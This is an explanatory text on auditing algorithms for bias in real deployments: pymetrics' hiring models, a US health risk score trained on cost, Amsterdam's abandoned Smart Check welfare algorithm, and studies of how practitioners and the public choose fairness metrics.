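Researchers need records from a hiring tool in use to learn what happens to real applicants, which an experiment with invented résumés can't show. Companies rarely let outsiders see such records, but the hiring company pymetrics is an exception. It set out to debias every model before deploying it, paid academics to check that it did so, and later gave a second group of researchers four years of results.

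### How pymetrics built its models

pymetrics scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. In one, for example, they pop balloons, which is supposed to measure their tolerance for risk. Nobody wins or loses. In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, described how the company turned this into a separate model for each job:

1. The employer picks high-performing employees in that job, typically 50 to 100 of them, and they play the games.
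2. pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
3. A computer searches for the formula that best tells the employees from the comparison group.
4. pymetrics runs the formula on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who reported their sex and race, and compares the groups' pass rates.
5. If any group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest, a data scientist tries other combinations of game features. If no combination works, pymetrics doesn't deploy a model.

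The formula never uses race or sex as an input. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an audit to safety tests for a new car and promised to "proactively debias each of our algorithms".

The formula is trained to distinguish employees who do well at this company from a sample of past players, not from employees who did badly. So it learns who plays like the current staff. If those employees also share a background that affects how they play, the formula may reward that background too.

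### An audit of the process

Wilson and colleagues, computer scientists at Northeastern University, audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received the money before delivering its findings. The auditors published the contract. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

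The auditors read the code for seven completed pymetrics models and had the full data for one. They tried to get the software to approve a biased model by giving it doctored employee data. Each time, it either removed the bias or did not approve the model. The software did not prevent data scientists from uploading untested models, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

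The auditors had agreed in advance not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine whether the company's games predict job performance. They checked only the tests that pymetrics ran on past players before deployment. These players had applied for other jobs at other employers, and the auditors warned that they might not resemble the next employer's applicants. The company told the auditors that it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not check this.

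pymetrics' own researchers later published results for about 400,000 real applicants, scored by 60 models. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic applicants compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men. None of these would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. But the Black–white ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, roughly one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8.

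### Position by position

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026) obtained a much larger set of pymetrics' records, covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's recommendation rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap was statistically significant.

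| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data on race | 772 | 883 |
| Of these, positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the best-performing one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a correction designed to keep these to about 5% of the significant results. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants (17.6%) instead of 82. An agency investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected result, because it would not be testing hundreds of positions.

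An invented example shows how an overall ratio of about 0.9 can hide gaps this large.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.88 |

The finance model recommends Black applicants half as often as white ones, but three-quarters of the applications are for warehouse jobs, where there is no gap. Pooling the two raises the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates enough to pass the four-fifths rule. If the warehouse model recommended 210 Black applicants instead of 180, the pooled ratio would be exactly 1 and would show no sign of the finance gap.

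Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, explains the result with an example in which opposite gaps cancel out. Dilution probably matters more in the real data, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. At the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was about 29 points below the best-performing group's. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Both figures are close to those in the table.

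The summary also claims that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show this because it did not measure what the same employers would have done without them. Many would have used a traditional test. On standard intelligence tests, Black candidates' average scores have typically been about one standard deviation lower than white candidates'. If half the white candidates passed such a test, about 16% of Black candidates would, an impact ratio of 0.32. pymetrics may therefore have reduced the gap at many employers while leaving an unacceptable one for some positions.

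### Why debiased models still had gaps

Nobody has established the cause. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guessed behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For instance, a person living in poverty may be more careful with risk than someone who has never missed a meal. She also noted that the models learn from each firm's current staff, who are probably not very diverse.

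Proxies could explain why the models needed debiasing, but not why debiasing failed. It may have failed partly because of the mismatch Wilson and colleagues had warned about, between past players and real applicants. A model with a ratio of 0.82 among past players passes the company's test, but a small difference between the two groups can push the ratio below 0.8 among applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the development records that would show how close each model came to failing the test.

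The estimates also rest on incomplete data, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race, so the gap may reflect their choices more than applicants' reluctance. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions. That is likely true of the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that allow the question differ from those that don't.

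The study does not show that any employer broke the law. A position with adverse impact may still use a job-related test, and the researchers had no data on how well anyone performed or whether a fairer model was available. They also used a single cut-off for "recommended", while some employers sort applicants into three or five tiers. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The records end in 2022, before employers began to screen applicants with large language models on any scale, so they provide little evidence about the tools that many applicants now face.

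### Should auditors pool positions?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should measure each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. A vendor's better record in warehouse jobs does not help an applicant who is turned down for a finance job. Pooling positions can hide a gap in one job, and it can also show an overall gap when there is none within any job, as in the earlier example from European law, where the women mostly applied for office jobs.

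They criticize New York City's guidance on Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of hiring tools. *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives an example in which a vendor hands an auditor data from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from the pooled data. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may also report each position separately, but a vendor has little reason to pay for that. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, limits the practice somewhat by letting an employer rely on a pooled audit only if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

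Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published under the law. They could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for in 62% of the audits, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one generated the applicants' scores at random.

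The best argument for pooling is that single positions often have too few applicants to judge. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications. With the overall racial mix, about 86 of these would come from people recorded as Black and 342 from people recorded as white. If a model recommended both groups at the same underlying rate of about 50%, the gap between them would vary by chance, falling within 12 points in 95% of such samples. When 58% of white applicants pass, a gap of about 12 points brings the ratio of pass rates down to 0.8. An audit of one average position could therefore easily miss a real violation or report one that isn't there. This is a reason to publish the uncertainty for each position and to pool similar jobs when numbers are small, rather than to pool warehouse jobs with bank jobs.

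Missing data can matter as much as pooling. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far it could move a ratio. Suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

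Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits will not produce accountability without standards and a regulator to enforce them. The pymetrics case supports this. Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics was unusually open and seems to have been right about everything it covered, but an employer who read only that the company had "passed" would have learned nothing about its own applicants.

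### Rejected everywhere

Because the records follow the same people from one employer to another, they also show how often an applicant is turned down for every position, which no group metric measures. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the average rate, that figure would have been only about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer, a second application may be scored by the same model on the same results.

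Creel and Hellman worry that the same program, used everywhere, could arbitrarily reject the same people each time. That worry could apply here, but repeated rejection isn't necessarily arbitrary. If the games measure something employers need, the same people should tend to fail, and human recruiters working independently would often reject them too.

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for repeated rejection in the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large employers, and found no more than chance would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, which would produce some repeated rejection under any method of selection.

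In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. But when the researchers limited each applicant to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied to, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

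### A health algorithm with the wrong label

In the best-known audit of an algorithm in use, the researchers did find the cause. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many use a risk score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

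The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify, although the algorithm did not use race.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this well, and care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor, less trust in the medical system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

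Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A perfect forecast of cost gives the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. The score is calibrated to cost within each group, but it understates the Black patient's illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing healthier white patients above the hospital's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at that threshold. The Black share of patients put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

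The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This change did not require separate thresholds or score adjustments by race.

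The new label can also understate Black patients' illness, because it counts diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have conditions that nobody has diagnosed. The researchers therefore checked laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. It is also debatable whether a programme like this should choose the sickest patients or the ones it would help most, who may not be the same people.

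News reports identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth. Within days of the study's publication in October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth in a letter to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum replied that the tool predicted cost accurately and that doctors should use it alongside their own judgement. In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organizations to write down what they ideally want to predict, compare it with what the algorithm actually predicts, and test each group's scores against that ideal.

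In 2024 the federal government adopted a broader rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to look for decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs. From May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Hospitals and insurers that start by checking inputs can easily miss a problem like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, which was in what the algorithm predicted.

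### Checking the label in hiring

The health researchers could find the faulty label because they had the scores, the cost that the algorithm predicted, and a separate record of what the hospital cared about. Bommasani and colleagues had only the scores and recommendations. These show how often each group passed, but not whether the people who passed were better at the job, so nobody can tell whether "plays like our current staff" is a poor label, as cost was.

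An employer can only partly audit a hiring algorithm with its own records, because they show job performance only for the people it hired. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first screen, whatever the algorithm recommends, and see how they do. She suggests repeating this regularly, since jobs may change faster than the algorithm that screens for them.

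## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam is one of the few organizations that have let outsiders follow a debiasing project from design to abandonment. The project was Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and internal documents. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses the model's results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a companion article with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, covers the people who built the system and those who opposed it.

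### Purpose and design

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, with less bias, fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

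The city began designing the system in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56, but a flag alone did not lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check the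 flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The model therefore learned from people someone had already found suspicious, but it would have to score everyone. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the model could learn that bias.

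### Four verdicts on the first model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last column shows the non-Dutch figure divided by the Dutch one.

| Metric | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | (TP+FP) / all | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP+FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
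| False positive share | FP / all | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP+TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these metrics. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so someone who cared only about whether investigators had good grounds for suspicion would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

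The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these rates differ, the impossibility theorems show that no imperfect model can equalize every measure in the table across the two groups and still do better than random selection.

### The metric the city chose

Amsterdam chose to equalize the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the number of people in that group. Its officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so members of each group should be equally likely to face one. They decided against equalizing the share of flags that were wrong because they considered that measure too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

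The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which calls the metric "group-size adjusted false positives", points out that it also has a practical advantage. An office can calculate it from its wrong flags and the size of each group, whereas a false positive rate also requires a count of the sound applications that were not flagged.

Two identities help to show the metric's weaknesses:

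false positive share = flagging rate × share of flags that are wrong

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with sound applications

A model could flag 40% of one group and be wrong about a quarter of the people it flagged, and flag 20% of another group and be wrong about half of them. By the first identity, both groups would have a false positive share of 10%, but investigators would visit twice as large a share of the first group.

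The second identity matters to people who have done nothing wrong. If two groups have the same share of applicants wrongly flagged, a sound application is more likely to be flagged in the group with proportionally fewer of them. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, matching the Dutch one, non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for Dutch ones. This objection is much weaker when few applications are faulty. With base rates of 9% and 7%, equal false positive shares would leave the two false positive rates within about 2% of each other.

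The metric also leaves out faulty applications that the model misses. By the figures above, the model missed 41% of those from non-Dutch applicants and 56% of those from Dutch ones. A miss can hurt the applicant, because if the city discovers the mistake later, it can demand its money back and push the person into debt. Preventing such debts was one of the project's aims.

Another Amsterdam team chose a different metric, the false positive *rate*, for a model that helped decide which suspected illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. In a City of Amsterdam blog post, the team's data scientists describe choosing it by working through a decision tree of questions about the model's use. Much like the welfare team, they concluded that investigations burden people and should happen only when necessary. They treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. The first Smart Check model would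 have met that standard on the share of wrong flags but failed it on the other three metrics.

The handbook acknowledged that there was no universally accepted definition of a fair model and no widely accepted way to set a limit on bias. It also mislabelled the flagging rate as "Positive Predictive Value". Its formula for equalized odds was true positives divided by all flags, which is the formula for positive predictive value, so an engineer who followed it would measure predictive parity instead.

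### Reweighing the data

The city tried the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

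The team also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organizations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model was better or worse than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data by Western or non-Western nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters.

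The correction substantially widened the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. This is unsurprising, because if a model flags only the more suspicious non-Western applicants, those flags will be correct more often, while the extra flags for Western applicants will tend to be correct less often. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and this gap widened too.

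The theorems prove that the gaps cannot all reach zero, but the gaps can all shrink. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the mathematics when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one metric will always increase it on another. Suppose better information had let the first model avoid half its wrong flags in each group while keeping all its correct ones. The gap in flagging rates would have fallen from 18.5 points to 16.5, the gap in the share of wrong flags from 6.3 to 4.7, and the other two gaps by half. Reweighing adds no information about applicants, so it is much more likely to narrow one gap while widening another.

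Reweighing was also an indirect way to reach the city's goal, because it pushes a model towards statistical parity without accounting for wrong flags. The first model flagged non-Western applicants too often and also wrongly flagged them too often, so one correction could reduce both gaps, but it was not guaranteed to keep doing so with new applicants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned officials in a letter that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. He said the city would find such biases hard to detect.

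### The live pilot

The city then piloted the reweighed model on incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the City of Amsterdam's project overview gives April as its start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The biases returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than the caseworkers'.

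Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, given how common investigation-worthy cases were in the training data. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of incoming applications were, and the two sets differed in no other way, those odds would shrink in proportion:

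real odds = 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%. By the cost rule for thresholds, investigating at 9% means treating a missed fault as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, the reverse of Blackstone's preference. The city presumably did not intend this, since it had set out to spare people needless investigations. The true figure is uncertain, because past investigations surely differed from new applications in other ways, and the 7% share that caseworkers flagged may not match the share that should have been flagged.

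### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team did not think the results were necessarily a reason to scrap the project, and wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. The council endorsed the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

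The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. As early as March 2022, it advised the city to abandon the experiment. Its members considered it discriminatory to treat traits such as age as signs of risk, and they objected to the lack of democratic control. They also argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed year of birth and some other features but continued the experiment.

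Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. Elected councillors had little say. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development.

The city's project overview describes the outcome more favourably than the journalists do. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the model led to more investigations with about the same success rate, which must produce more mistakes. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code.

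The result on bias may be better described as inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap of 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags. A ratio of 1.22 would also have fallen just inside the range that the holiday-rental team accepted.

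### What remains unexplained

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The low threshold is a good explanation for the excess of flags, but it doesn't explain why they fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Chance may account for some of the change. The correction for nationality may also have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, who were a different group from the people in the earlier test.

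The pilot's errors also followed the same pattern as the caseworkers'. Perhaps something both processes shared, such as how investigators judged the cases they received, made flags against women and Dutch nationals look wrong more often. For example, if investigators found fault with non-Dutch applications too readily, the records would understate how many non-Dutch people the model had wrongly flagged. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with the records, because they rely on the investigators' own verdicts to define a wrong flag.

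Outsiders could check only part of the work. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The totals covered one attribute at a time, including gender, nationality, age and parenthood, so the reporters could not check how the model treated migrant women, the group de Zwart had worried about.

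The city also could not fully reproduce its own analysis. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighed model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them. But without the original test set, the city will struggle to work out why a later test gave different results.

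### A bad idea or a bad execution

De Zwart credits Amsterdam with using every tool that advocates of "responsible AI" recommend, but argues that it pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, past data cannot justify judgements about what a person will do, and the city never showed that it needed the algorithm enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He asks why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

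The pilot supports this view less than it seems to. De Zwart and the Participation Council made their main objections before the pilot began, and those objections would have applied just as well to a model with equal error rates. If profiling welfare applicants is wrong, it would still have been wrong had the pilot succeeded. The results do support De Zwart's narrower warning that correcting one bias can leave or create others.

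Poor execution is a convincing explanation for why the model flagged too many people for investigation, but a less convincing one for its bias. The team trained the model on an unrepresentative set of cases, kept a threshold that suited that set, corrected for one attribute with a method aimed at a different metric, and tested the result on a small number of people. A competent team could fix most of these faults, and raising the threshold would have been easy. But if the engineers couldn't explain why the bias reversed, they had no basis for promising that another year of work would have removed it.

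Amsterdam's execution wasn't careless by the standards of the time. The city had a budget, outside advisers, an interpretable model, a bias test and a baseline from its caseworkers, but still did not foresee what would happen over one summer. Even if better engineering could have saved Smart Check, the city had no reliable way to know beforehand that its own was inadequate. The pilot did at least reveal the problem while few people were affected.

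The process was still biased after the city stopped, because the city went back to the caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

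In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a practical guideline for judging whether profiling algorithms are fair, according to *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) by TNO, a research organization that helped write the guideline. Amsterdam had already turned its attention to bias in its human process. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every human being has it. The letter announces a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom the city investigates. Random checks could also have shown how many faulty applications Smart Check missed in each group, but the city would have had to investigate people it had no reason to suspect.

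## What practitioners do and what the public thinks fair

Amsterdam's welfare team chose a fairness metric, explained why, and measured its model against it. Most of the practitioners whom researchers have interviewed have not done all three.

### Interviews with product teams

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, made the first systematic study of what commercial teams do about fairness. They interviewed 35 people at 10 large companies, from 25 teams working on products such as chatbots, translation and image captioning, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Researchers at the time mostly treated the training data as fixed and tried to debias the model, while product teams were more likely to change the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, which was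 the most common remedy.

Of the roughly 70 survey respondents who were asked, only 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had a fairness metric. Some interviewees had looked for metrics in the research literature, but the ones they found suited decisions such as lending and did not fit a search engine or a captioning tool. When one captioning tool kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team solved the problem without a metric by replacing both words with "healthcare professional".

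Many teams also had no record of which group each person belonged to, or knew only the overall mix for a school or region. One team that made hiring software built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it.

Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said their team gave it none. The interviewees were probably more committed to fairness than most, because Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had received bad press over bias.

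Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos avoided this problem in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) by not mentioning fairness when they recruited. Of the 26 practitioners they interviewed, three used fairness metrics such as statistical parity or equalized odds, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. One said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But overall accuracy does not depend on whom the mistakes affect. The tax tool is right about 72% of all returns, and it would still be if most of its wrong flags fell on group B instead of group A.

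When fairness competed with performance or a deadline, 16 of the 26 practitioners left it out of the decision. One called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Four treated it as a core value, and some of them would postpone a release for it.

Four of the practitioners named unclear definitions or metrics as a challenge, compared with 12 who named problems with data. The lack of an agreed definition may therefore hold back fewer projects than one would expect from the academic debate, since many teams never get as far as choosing one. But the lack of a definition may also be part of the reason they don't get that far. One interviewee said that members of the team understood fairness differently and had no clear metric.

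A sample of twenty-six people is too small to estimate how common any of this is, and the interviewers had to explain the concept of fairness to some of them. The two studies also can't show whether practice improved after 2019, because they recruited such different people.

Less is known about how the minority who use a metric choose it. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that experts tend to pick popular metrics that are easy to implement. Some use their organization's standard metrics or reuse those from a previous evaluation. Colleagues with these habits could agree on a metric without anyone asking whether it suits the case.

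### What public code shows

In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, for projects that used any of 13 free fairness libraries (ready-made code for measuring or reducing bias). They found 204 projects, about 70% of which were tutorials or explorations of what the libraries could do. The other 60 dealt with a practical task, such as approving credit or predicting which patients would drop out of care, although this does not mean that a bank or hospital ever used them.

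Of these 60 projects, 83% used general-purpose counts, such as the number of false positives, and 17% used a ready-made group metric. A programmer can build a group metric out of the counts, so the share using group metrics may be higher than 17%. None used a metric of individual fairness.

Of the debiasing the researchers found, 45% changed the training process, 38% changed the data, and 17% adjusted the outputs. Adjusting the outputs was the least common approach, even though it worked at least as well as any other in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Programmers may have had good reasons to avoid it, since it usually requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made.

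Projects with the same purpose used different methods. The credit-approval projects used methods of all three types, and so did the disease-prediction projects. This is only weak evidence that competent people disagree. One credit-scoring project contains code for at least three methods, so some of the variety comes from programmers trying things out. Two projects may also use different methods to improve the same metric. But the code shows no sign of a standard method for either task.

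Das and colleagues sorted 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages by topic and found that about a fifth asked for opinions, including on which metric to use in a given situation.

Programmers have also stopped updating most of the free tools. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found 62 of them, of which 32% were active in 2024, meaning someone had changed the code within the past year. The other 68% may still be useful, since a finished tool can keep working without changes. A bigger limitation is that only 10 of the tools support language models, while 52 support programs that sort people or things into categories.

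Both studies leave out private code, where companies such as pymetrics keep their models. Those companies face lawsuits and regulators, so they may test more carefully than the average project on GitHub, or they may test less for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

### What lay people choose

Early surveys covered a program's inputs. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) surveyed 576 people about the information that COMPAS uses, and most judged half of the inputs unfair to use in bail decisions. This is a clear objection to COMPAS, but it does not help in choosing between ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's, because both measure the program's results.

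Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested people's views of results. They showed each participant ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and actual outcome, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and asked, "Which of the two algorithms is more discriminatory?" Each participant answered up to 20 times, and a computer picked each new pair of algorithms to narrow down which of four metrics best explained the answers so far. One hundred people judged predictions of crime and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer.

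| Metric that clearly fitted a participant's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| None of the four | 14% | 24% |

Most people seemed to object when an algorithm flagged one group more often, even if the flags were correct. One participant wondered afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" The researchers had instead expected most people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and about accuracy in the medical one.

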